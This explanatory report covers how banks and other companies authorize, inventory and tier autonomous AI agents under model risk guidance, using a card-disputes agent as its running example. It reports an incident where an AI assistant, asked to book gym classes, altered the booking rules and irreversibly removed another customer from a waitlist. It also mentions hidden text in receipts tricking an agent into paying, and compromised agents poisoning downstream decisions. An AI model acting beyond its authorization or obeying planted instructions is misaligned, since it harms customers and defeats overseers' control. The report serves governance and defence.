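# How companies decide whether to deploy autonomous AI agents

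## What it means to authorize an AI agent, and who takes part

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to take actions, such as sending a payment or changing a record. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do back-office work. Someone in the company has to give permission before an agent may act on its systems, money or customers. In a large company, that decision involves the manager who wants the agent, the engineers, the security staff, the lawyers, the risk teams and sometimes the board. Banks have the most developed procedures because they were approving and monitoring statistical models long before AI agents existed.

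Large companies are adopting agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, reports that 40% of respondents at organizations with revenues above $1 billion say they are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the figure is 22%. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders, 74% expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. These figures depend on what each respondent counts as an agent, and Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise skepticism about claims of AI adoption because there is no clear definition.

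### What makes a system an agent

Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle card disputes, routine cases in which a customer says a charge is wrong. The bank receives 10,000 disputes a month, the average refund is $80, and the agent may refund at most $500 per case. The agent reads the customer's claim, looks up the transaction, decides whether the bank owes a refund, pays any refund due, and writes to the customer.

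The same department may already use a model that estimates the probability that a charge was fraudulent, say 70%. An employee reads the estimate, has a chance to notice if it is wrong, and decides what to do before any money moves. An agent, by contrast, carries out a decision itself. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, similarly distinguishes older systems, which only gave advice or outputs, from agents, which execute actions over time after people set their goals, constraints and permissions (ASD, 2026).

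The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the components of an agent in more detail. A language model does the reasoning, written instructions set its role and limits, and a memory stores information from earlier interactions. An ordinary chatbot can have all of these, but an agent also plans a series of steps and calls tools, the software connections through which it writes to a database or performs a transaction. Without the refund tool, the bank's disputes agent could only give advice.

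IMDA concedes that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. It focuses on agents that run on language models but notes that others follow fixed rules. A system could also act on its own without anyone calling it an agent. For example, a bank could connect its fraud score directly to its refund system, which would then move money with no employee involved.

When a company authorizes an AI system, what the system has the power to do matters more than what it is called. *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rests on this idea. The OCC issued it on 4 November to help examiners assess banks' use of AI, which the agency calls "super intelligence", a term taken from an executive order. The OCC writes that a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could present greater risk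 than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks, but they can use it to see what an examiner may ask about.

### What an authorization contains

*Security Authorization*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives "authorization" two meanings. The first is a permission that lets a system entity use a system resource. The disputes agent has this permission once its login works on the refund system. The second is a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to "explicitly accept the risk" of doing so. An agent can easily have one without the other, because an engineer can grant the permission in a few minutes, while the decision requires someone who will answer for the losses.

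NIST writes for federal agencies, but its second meaning is close to what a company needs: a recorded decision, by someone with the power to make it, that a given agent may take given actions under given conditions. IMDA advises, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves. If a disputes clerk may refund up to $200, the clerk cannot give the agent a limit of $500. Someone more senior has to set that limit, and the bank should record who did.

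An authorization is a grant of power, and a complete one has five parts: purpose, permitted actions, data and systems, limits, and duration.

The purpose of the disputes agent is to settle card disputes brought by the bank's own customers. A purpose alone leaves too much open, including how the agent may achieve it, as an incident in Australia showed. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that was asked to reserve gym classes and changed the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Nobody had approved either action, though the user had approved the goal.

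The authorization therefore lists the actions the agent may take. The disputes agent might be allowed to read a claim, ask for a receipt, pay or refuse a refund, and send a letter, but not to close an account or change an address. The next part, data and systems, specifies which records and systems the agent may use for these actions. It might, for instance, have access to the transaction records for the disputed card but not to the customer's mortgage file.

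Limits are the numerical caps on what an agent may do and the points at which it must stop. The $500 cap is one, but it applies to each case and doesn't limit the total. If every case ended in a refund of average size, the bank would pay out $800,000 a month. If something went wrong and the agent paid the maximum on every case, the bank would pay out $5 million without any single payment breaking the rule. To rule this out, the bank also needs a cap on the daily or monthly total.

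Duration is the part of an authorization most easily forgotten. An approval without an end date can stay in force after the model, the staff and the case volumes have changed from what the approver had in mind. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, an online copy of a NIST security control, requires organizations to update their authorizations at a frequency they set.

The OCC's list is close to these five parts. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what the agent should and should not do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it could take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. In place of an end date, the OCC suggests that the bank revisit the document after a material change, meaning a change to the model, tools, data, permissions or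 use that is large enough to require a new authorization. Unlike an end date, this trigger works only if someone notices the change.

### Four decisions that can pass for one

By the time the disputes agent pays its first refund, the bank has made up to four decisions about it. The bank may have bought a tool, and it may have built an agent, either on top of that tool or from scratch. It has also given the agent access to live systems and let it act without a person approving each step. A bank can make any of these decisions without making the next. For example, it can buy a disputes product and never switch on the payment function, or build an agent and keep it in a test environment with made-up customers.

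Problems arise when a company treats an early approval as if it were a later one. A signed contract commits money to a supplier, but it doesn't authorize an agent to access a customer's account. Companies can also acquire software without buying it. In the McKinsey survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A company that relies on its purchasing department to spot new software will miss software that its own staff build.

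Access and autonomy are the hardest pair to tell apart, but IMDA defines them separately. It uses "action-space" for the range of actions an agent may take, which depends mainly on its tools. "Autonomy" is the degree to which the agent decides when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For example, two disputes agents could have the same refund tool and the same $500 cap, but one waits for an employee to approve each refund while the other pays at once. Their access is identical, but only the second can send money to the wrong customer before anyone has checked the refund.

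Two terms describe the employee's position. Human-in-the-loop means a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means a person watches the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's definition also includes the words "practical ability". A supervisor who reads a list of yesterday's refunds each morning does not meet that requirement, because the refunds have already been paid.

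IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person directs and approves every step. At the second, the agent stops for approval at significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it stops only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it runs without approval while people observe, perhaps through an audit afterwards. This last level can fall short of human-on-the-loop oversight, because a person who only audits the agent's actions afterwards cannot intervene in them.

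Having an employee approve every refund is expensive, and employees can start approving refunds out of habit. At three minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 cases a month takes 500 hours, or about three full-time employees. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has worked well so far. After several hundred correct refunds in a row, an employee may well click "approve" without reading, and the bank would then be paying for very little checking.

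### Who takes part

Most large companies, and nearly all banks, divide the people involved in deciding whether to deploy an AI agent into three lines. The first line is the business, which owns the risk. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which challenge how the business manages that risk, and the third is internal audit, which checks both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the standard account of this model, cautions that the lines describe roles and need not match the organization chart. Despite the numbering, all three lines work at the same time.

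The first line includes the use-case owner, the named business manager who asks for the agent and is accountable for what it does. For the disputes agent, this would probably be the head of card disputes. The technology team builds or configures the agent, tests it and connects it to the bank's systems. The IIA also counts support functions like this team as first line.

The second line involves more roles. The security chief protects the company's systems from attack and looks at what an attacker could do with an agent. Security often belongs to more than one line, since the same department may run the defences and judge whether they are good enough. Legal and compliance staff work out which laws and contracts apply and whether the agent's conduct would comply with them. Privacy staff look at which personal data the agent reads, keeps and passes on.

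Model risk management (MRM) is the bank function that tests, approves and monitors models whose errors could cause loss. Its practices come from SR 11-7, a guidance document from US regulators. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with guidance that does not cover agentic AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Vendor risk staff examine outside suppliers, including the company whose language model the agent runs on.

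A risk committee of senior managers sits above these functions and takes up cases that are too large or too contested for one department. The board decides how much risk the company will accept overall and hears about the most important uses of AI, but seldom reviews individual agents. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the others did their jobs and reports to the board.

The people who challenge the business are less independent than the diagram suggests. The IIA states that second-line roles are part of management's responsibilities and "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. Internal audit keeps its independence by staying out of management's decisions. An auditor who helped approve the disputes agent could not credibly audit it the following year.

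Each participant comes to the disputes agent with different questions.

| Participant | Questions about the disputes agent |
|---|---|
| Use-case owner | How many of the 10,000 monthly cases can it settle alone, and who takes the rest? |
| Technology team | Which tools does it need? If a payment fails halfway, could the agent pay the customer twice? |
| Security chief | Whose credentials does it use? Could text hidden in a claim or a receipt trick it into paying? |
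| Legal and compliance | Do its refusals meet the deadlines and notice rules for card disputes? Can the bank explain each one? |
| Privacy | How much of a customer's spending history does it read, and does any of it leave the bank? |
| MRM | How often does it pay or refuse wrongly, and do some groups of customers fare worse? (An error rate of 1% means 100 wrong decisions a month.) |
| Vendor risk | Can the supplier change the underlying model without notice? What happens if the service stops? |
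| Risk committee | With all the controls in place, is the remaining risk acceptable, and who accepts it by name? |
| Board | Does an agent that pays customers without individual approval fit the risk the bank has agreed to take? |
| Internal audit | Can an auditor reconstruct a single refund from the records? Does the agent still do only what the bank approved? |

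## What bank model risk guidance says about agents

For fifteen years, US banks approved and checked their statistical models under SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which does not cover AI agents. Now a bank that wants to authorize an agent to handle disputes has no federal model risk guidance written for such agents. It still has the validators, committees and forms it built up under SR 11-7, and these will probably shape how it treats the agent.

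### SR 11-7, the old template

The Federal Reserve and OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. Earlier guidance had concentrated on testing models, while this one also covered how banks build and use them and who is responsible for them. A columnist in American Banker traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and had too little independent review to catch the mistake. OCC official Mark Levonian said when the guidance came out that "model risk should be treated like other risks" (OCC, 2011).

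The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to data, which could include expert judgment, and produces numerical estimates. The bank's fraud score is a percentage, so it is clearly a model. The disputes agent is harder to classify. Its language model is a statistical system, but the agent produces a letter to a customer and an instruction to pay $80, and neither is an estimate. A bank could have argued either way, but it would have gained little by showing that the agent was not a model, because the regulators added in a footnote that approaches outside the definition should also be subject to "a rigorous control process".

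SR 11-7 defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on model outputs that are wrong or misused. An error in a model's theory, data or code can produce wrong answers even when staff use the model as intended. For example, the disputes agent might misread receipts in foreign currencies. A sound model can also do harm when someone uses it for a job it wasn't designed for, as would happen if the bank started sending the agent disputes about bank transfers, which follow different rules. More testing on card disputes would not reveal this misuse.

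The regulators also asked banks to consider their models together, because several can fail at once if they share data, assumptions or methods. This concern is more pressing with agents, because a bank may run dozens of them on one supplier's language model. A single flaw could then affect disputes, customer service and back-office work on the same day.

#### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to the guidance, says effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". Incentives are stronger when the challengers did not build the model and have no stake in its approval. Competence covers technical skill and, for validators, familiarity with the business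 that uses the model. Influence means managers have to act on the findings. A practical sign of this, according to the regulators, is that the bank can point to cases in which validation led it to change a model or the way it used one.

The guidance cautions against leaving a business unit to question its own models, since users seldom question a result that favors them. Suppose a bank's agent for card disputes wrongly refuses 200 claims a month, worth $80 each. The bank keeps $16,000 a month that it owes to customers, and the department's figures improve. The head of card disputes has little reason to look for a fault, so someone outside the department has to check.

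#### Validation

Validation is a critical review of whether a system works as intended and what its limits are. SR 11-7 divides validation into three parts, which are easiest to explain using the fraud score.

To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators study the model's design. They ask why the developers chose its variables, whether the data represent the bank's own customers, and how much the score changes when an input changes slightly. If the score jumps from 20% to 90% because a purchase happened one minute later, the model is unstable.

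Ongoing monitoring begins when the model goes into use. Validators check that the data still arrive complete and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They compare the score with the results of other models. They also study overrides, cases where an employee ignored or reversed the score, because a high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what later happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 charges a 70% chance of fraud, about 700 should turn out to be fraudulent. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model.

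Under the guidance, a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model was supposed to fix them before using it, or use it only under very tight constraints. If the model couldn't be fixed, the bank should reject it. If the bank couldn't finish the necessary tests in advance, for instance because it had too little data, it should tell users and senior managers and add other controls to compensate. After launch, it should review each model at least once a year and validate any material change.

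#### The inventory and the division of duties

The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted one party in each bank to keep an inventory of all its models, including those under development and those recently retired. Each entry was to list the model's purpose, any restrictions on use, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible, the validation dates and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. A bank that already keeps such an inventory can add its agents to it, but will need new columns for their tools and permissions.

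The division of duties resembled the three lines. The board was ultimately responsible and had to ensure that model risk stayed within its tolerance, while senior managers ran the system and reported to it. The model owner, in the business unit, was accountable for how the model was used and how it performed, and had to tell the validators about new or changed models. Control staff managed the validation work and could restrict a model's use. They could also let a model run before validation was complete, but the regulators wanted deadlines and limits on use in such cases. Internal audit assessed whether the whole arrangement worked, without repeating the validation. Auditors who had done validation work were not to take part in that assessment.

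### What changed in April 2026

The three federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued the new guidance together. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering, and the agency's handbook for examiners on model risk. Those documents contained much of the detail that examiners and banks had relied on.

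The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model more narrowly than the 2011 guidance did. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, and simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet no longer counts. In 2011, regulators had singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. The new definition also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A basic program that pays refunds by rule therefore falls outside the guidance, regardless of how much money it pays out.

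The regulators also narrowed the definition of model risk. It is now the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7 also listed damage to the bank's reputation. (The Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, according to a note on the old cover letter.) This matters for the disputes agent because a wrong refusal costs the customer $80 and saves the bank the same amount. A reviewer who counts only the bank's direct losses could rate an agent that refuses too often as safe, at least until complaints, legal claims or penalties arrive.

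How much scrutiny a model deserves depends on its materiality, which regulators now define by exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it, for example by portfolio size. Purpose is a judgment about what the model is for, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher. Either factor can make a model material. For the disputes agent, exposure would be at most $800,000 a month at the average refund, which is small for a large bank. Its purpose counts for more, because customers have legal rights in a card dispute and the agent decides whether they get their money back. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material.

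SR 26-2 is "most relevant" to organizations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models or do business that community banks traditionally do not. SR 11-7 applied to banks of every size, in proportion to their use of models. The OCC had already loosened it in 2025 by telling community banks that it did not require them to validate models every year.

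The biggest change is that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the regulators add that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce numerical estimates | Only "complex" ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules are out |
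| Harm in view | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Validation before use | Expected, with extra controls if incomplete | General practice, with room for urgent business needs |
| Review after launch | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
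| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance leaves the requirement for effective challenge almost unchanged. Challengers still need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organization to force a change. But the regulators now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how the bank organizes its risk function. A bank could read this as permission to move validators closer to developers, which might speed up approvals but would also weaken the incentives that SR 11-7 was meant to protect.

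#### Was the old guidance really a rule?

The columnist in American Banker doubts that the label "guidance" means much. According to the column, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act and so carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". The column gives no date or case number, so the claim should be treated as unconfirmed.

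Even if the GAO did reach that conclusion, it would not show that SR 11-7 was binding. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them, and it defines "rule" broadly enough to include documents that don't bind any bank. The wording of SR 11-7 is better evidence that banks had to take it seriously. The regulators told all banks to make their policies consistent with the "supervisory expectations" in it, and few banks would have told an examiner that they had chosen to ignore them. The OCC's news release also called the document a clear statement of expectations.

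### Agents fall outside, but banks must still govern them

SR 26-2 excludes agents in its third footnote. The regulators write that generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore out of scope. They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for any tool the document does not cover. The bank still has to govern its disputes agent, but it has to work out how to do so itself.

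The principles still apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance can cover a model but not the agent that uses it. The fraud score is an ordinary statistical model, so a large bank would validate it under SR 26-2. The disputes agent is out of scope, even though it may read that score before deciding whether to pay. If a wrong refund leads to a complaint, the bank will still have to examine the score and the agent together.

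Bankers have mostly liked the change. According to American Banker, the American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the guidance as making room for responsible innovation. The case for this view is that SR 11-7 suited statistical models that give the same answer every time, and that banks slowed useful projects while trying to fit language models into it. The columnist accepts this case and thinks the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit, but sees a danger in the OCC having put nothing in its place.

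*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) also argues that banks are still obliged to face the risks, even though the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) contends that examiners have tools they can use now. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that federal agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and that some state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

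The regulators treated the exclusion as provisional. In April, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including agents. It is not clear whether they have done so. A request would only collect comments, and any new guidance would come later. Five months after the OCC's statement, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside the federal model risk guidance.

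### How well the old principles fit an agent

Banks could apply SR 11-7 to their agents, with good reason. Most of it is about people's responsibilities and has little to do with a model's mathematics. Under it, every model has an owner, a reviewer who did not build it, an entry in a register and someone with the power to restrict it. The disputes agent needs all of these. Banks also already have the staff for this work, and those staff have spent years telling business managers that promising systems are not ready. A bank starting from nothing would need a long time to build that standing.

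The main objection is that SR 11-7 assumes a person reads a model's output before the bank acts on it, whereas the disputes agent pays refunds without anyone reading its output first. SR 11-7 defines model risk in terms of decisions "based on" model outputs and reports, and one of the three components of a model is a reporting component, which turns estimates into useful business information. Many of the remedies also need a reader, such as having users understand the model's limits, put less weight on a doubtful output, or consult other information.

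The assumption that a person reviews a model's output never fully held, since banks let scoring models approve some loans and block some card payments automatically long before they had agents. Still, removing that review lets more errors reach customers. If a model handles 10,000 cases a month with a 1% error rate, it makes 100 errors. An employee who reviews each recommendation and catches 60 of them reduces the number that reach customers to 40. An agent that acts alone also generates no overrides, and under SR 11-7 a rising number of overrides was one sign that a model was going wrong. A bank can choose to replace that signal by paying staff to re-examine a sample of finished cases.

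Outcomes analysis is also harder with an agent. The bank eventually learns whether many of the charges given a fraud score were fraudulent, but it may never learn whether an agent was right to refuse a refund. Some customers who deserved one will give up, and their cases will look the same in the data as correct refusals. A bank would need people to judge a sample of refusals independently, and experienced staff may disagree about the difficult ones.

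An agent's error rate can also change suddenly between reviews. At an error rate of 1%, the agent makes 1,200 wrong decisions between annual reviews. If the supplier updates the underlying language model and the rate rises to 5%, the agent makes 500 in the first month. SR 11-7 covered this case in principle, since it called for validation of material changes and more frequent reviews where warranted, but the yearly schedule that many banks built around it is too slow to catch such a change early.

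The American Banker column also objects that SR 11-7 governed individual models, while agents work in networks where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and an early mistake spreads. It cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that a single compromised agent "poisoned 87% of downstream decision-making within four hours", but it does not describe the test, so a bank can infer little from the number about its own systems. The column also overstates the contrast with SR 11-7. In 2011 the regulators told banks to consider interactions and dependencies among models, to test how one model's results affect others that use them, and to list in the inventory any models that feed into another. They did not foresee a chain of systems that act on one another's outputs within seconds.

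The most serious gap may be permissions. SR 11-7 deals at length with whether a model's output is right but barely addresses what a system has the power to do. A validator could measure the disputes agent's accuracy on 5,000 past cases without checking whether its login also works on the mortgage system, or whether a sentence hidden in a receipt could make it pay. These checks belong to the security team, and a bank that puts its agents only through model validation will miss them.

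Model risk guidance is therefore most useful for governing agents. Its principles on ownership, independent challenge, the inventory and the power to restrict use need little change. The tests need more work because many rely on numerical forecasts or on a person who reads the output, and access controls have to come from elsewhere. The OCC seems to have reached a similar view by November, seven months after it and the other regulators excluded agents from the guidance. Under its examiner framework, according to Morrison Foerster, certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for agents, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to how quickly the system changes, how much its answers vary and how much it relies on outside suppliers.

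### The OCC's examiner framework

The framework of 4 November is the closest thing to a federal text on agents in banks. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the disputes agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it settle only card disputes, and where does the bank record this? |
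| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to a customer if it refuses wrongly? |
| Control | Human oversight, whether in the loop or on it; cybersecurity; privacy and data governance; legal compliance; model risk management | What stops it from paying the same claim twice? |
| Oversight | Accountability and governance; human oversight; reporting and transparency; monitoring of performance | Who watches it, and who answers for it? |
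| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | If the bank switches it off, who handles 10,000 cases a month? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the $500 cap still works? |

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. Where these are serious, a bank might give the agent less autonomy, have people oversee it more directly and commission more independent validation. The document also includes an example of how to sort agents into risk tiers.

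The framework creates no enforceable requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are to adjust their work to the bank's size and complexity and to how much a given use of AI matters. A bank that knows which sixteen subjects an examiner may raise will still prepare written answers, which are easier to produce before the examination than during it. The lack of formal expectations helps a bank that has departed from the framework for good reasons, because the examiner cannot treat the departure alone as a failing.

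The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for it, but the board and senior management "may establish an SI risk appetite", according to Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance component. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that a board is willing to accept. A bank with a handful of agents could count the disputes agent's possible losses within its existing limit for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes and systems. If a bank has several hundred agents, its board may want to set a limit for all of them together, since a fault in a shared language model would affect many at once.

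The OCC expects to revise the framework regularly as the technology and its uses change. It says it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### State examiners

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks but a much smaller share of the industry's assets, because the largest banks mostly hold national charters. State regulators acted before the OCC did. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers in September that examiners may use.

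The state guide matters most for small banks. Many of them are well below the $30 billion mark at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant, and they may have no model risk department. According to PYMNTS, the guide covers generative AI, which the federal guidance leaves out. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that by mid-November the states were making AI part of routine supervision for banks and other financial companies. Those companies can now expect to document how they use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers.

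What examiners have asked individual banks this year is harder to establish, because examination results are confidential. The American Banker columnist predicts that they will ask how a bank monitors and tests its agents and what its effective challenge consists of, on general safety and soundness grounds that don't depend on model guidance. The columnist's harder test is whether the bank could name the one person accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". This is one critic's expectation, but it agrees with the OCC framework, which includes both accountability and independent challenge. Naming that person should be easy for the disputes agent, whose use-case owner is the head of card disputes, and harder for an agent that three departments share.

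### Britain, Canada and Singapore

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, in force since May 2024, resembles SR 11-7 in much of its content but defines a model more broadly. A model's output may be qualitative as well as quantitative, so the disputes agent's decision to refuse a claim could count as model output, whereas under SR 11-7 a bank could have argued that it did not. The five principles of SS1/23 cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models, and each must make a senior manager responsible for the framework.

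Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods and doesn't require a model's "results" to be numbers. The American agencies, by contrast, have kept their model risk guidance for traditional models and dealt with agents separately.

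In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines specifically on AI for consultation. They cover all financial institutions and explicitly include generative AI and AI agents. Under the draft, an institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Rating reliance addresses the weakness in the older model guidance, because a disputes agent that pays at once would get a different rating from one that waits for an employee's approval, even if the two are otherwise identical. MAS proposed giving institutions twelve months to adapt after it issues the final guidelines.

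## Describing the agent and assigning its risk tier

The use-case owner (for the disputes agent, the head of card disputes) first describes the agent in a request file. The bank copies the main facts into the inventory of all its agents, and reviewers use those facts to assign a risk tier. The tier determines how much review the agent needs and who may approve it, so a mistake in the description can let a dangerous agent through with a light review.

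### The request file

The request file sets out the purpose, actions, data and limits that the owner wants the bank to authorize. It also names the supplier, the people or systems that may start the agent, and the fallback if the bank has to switch it off.

| Entry | What the owner might write for the disputes agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle card disputes brought by the bank's own customers |
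| Not for | Disputes about bank transfers, business accounts, or claims already in court |
| Who may invoke it | The claims system, after a customer logs in and files a claim |
| Data | The claim, any receipts, and transactions on the disputed card |
| Tools | Transaction lookup, refund payment, letters |
| Permitted actions | Ask for a receipt, pay or refuse a refund, write to the customer |
| Limits | $500 per case and $40,000 per day |
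| Owner | The head of card disputes, by name |
| Supplier | The company that provides the language model, and the version in use |
| Fallback | Trained staff who can take over the cases, with their number |

The exclusions matter because people will want to use an agent that handles card disputes well for other work. If the file just said "disputes", a manager could start sending the agent claims about bank transfers without thinking of this as a change. A written exclusion makes it clear that the bank has to authorize the new use first.

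Specifying who may invoke an agent is getting harder. In *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026), Anjelica Dortch of ICBA, a trade group for community banks, says bankers have to assume that customers are giving AI agents their credentials. A customer's software could then file 50 claims overnight. At $500 each, the disputes agent might pay that customer $25,000 without exceeding the cap on any single case. The owner should therefore state whether the agent may accept claims from other software, and how many it may accept per customer per day.

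Owners can easily write "staff will take over" as the fallback without checking that enough staff remain. If an employee needs 15 minutes to settle a dispute from scratch, a day's 333 cases take about 83 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. A department that has cut its team to three since deploying the agent has no fallback, and the bank will be reluctant to switch the agent off even when it should.

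### What counts as one entry in the inventory

A bank could register the language model, the agent built on it, each use case, or the whole workflow from the customer's claim to the final letter. Banks are used to registering models, but dozens of agents may run on one language model, and an entry for the model would not show which of them can pay out money. An entry for the agent shows its tools and permissions, but two departments might use the same agent under different rules and for different customers, one for card disputes and the other for complaints about fees.

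A use case is an agent put to a particular purpose. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests assessing risk by use case. A workflow is wider and includes the fraud score the agent reads and the system that sends the money. Registering whole workflows gives the most complete picture, but their boundaries are hard to draw because most of a bank's systems are connected in some way.

IBM Promontory's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* recommends an inventory that treats agentic systems as combinations of models, agents, tools and workflows. A bank could, for example, authorize each use case and link its entry to separate records for the models and tools it depends on. When a supplier announces a new version of its language model, the bank can then look up every use case the change affects.

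IBM Promontory lists the extra columns that agents need: the agent's level of autonomy, its authority to use tools, whether it learns while in use, and how a person can override it. myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-1.6*, an online copy of part of NIST's AI risk guidance, adds incident response plans, links to the source code, and contact details for the people responsible. An engineer who discovers on a Sunday that the disputes agent is paying claims twice will need those contact details most.

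### Finding agents that nobody registered

An inventory built from request files contains only agents whose owners filed a request. Without filing one, an employee can install a browser extension that reads and sends email, or connect a personal AI account to a work spreadsheet. A supplier's routine update can also add an agent to software the bank has used for years.

Agents missing from the inventory still leave traces. To act on a company's systems, an agent needs a login or a digital key, and somebody usually pays for the language model behind it. The security team can compare the list of active keys and software accounts with the inventory and follow up on any key without a matching entry. It can also look for network traffic to AI suppliers and search cloud bills and expense claims for model charges.

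Agents that run under an employee's own login are the hardest to find, because the records show the employee's name. The pattern of activity can still reveal them. If an account opens 300 customer records in ten minutes at three in the morning, software is probably using it.

Finding these agents also depends on how the company treats staff who report them. If registering an agent means losing it for three months, staff won't register it. The company could instead let agents that only read or draft keep running during review, and immediately suspend only those that can make payments or delete or change something. NIST calls for inventories that are "resourced according to organizational risk priorities", which would support focusing most of the search on systems where an agent could do serious damage.

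### The factors that set the tier

The OCC's examiner framework, which does not bind banks, ends with an illustrative method for assigning tiers and illustrative tier definitions. Under its main principle, a bank may classify an agent by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", roughly how much of a decision passes from people to software. Morrison Foerster's summary gives a longer list of factors: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, permission scope and interdependencies.

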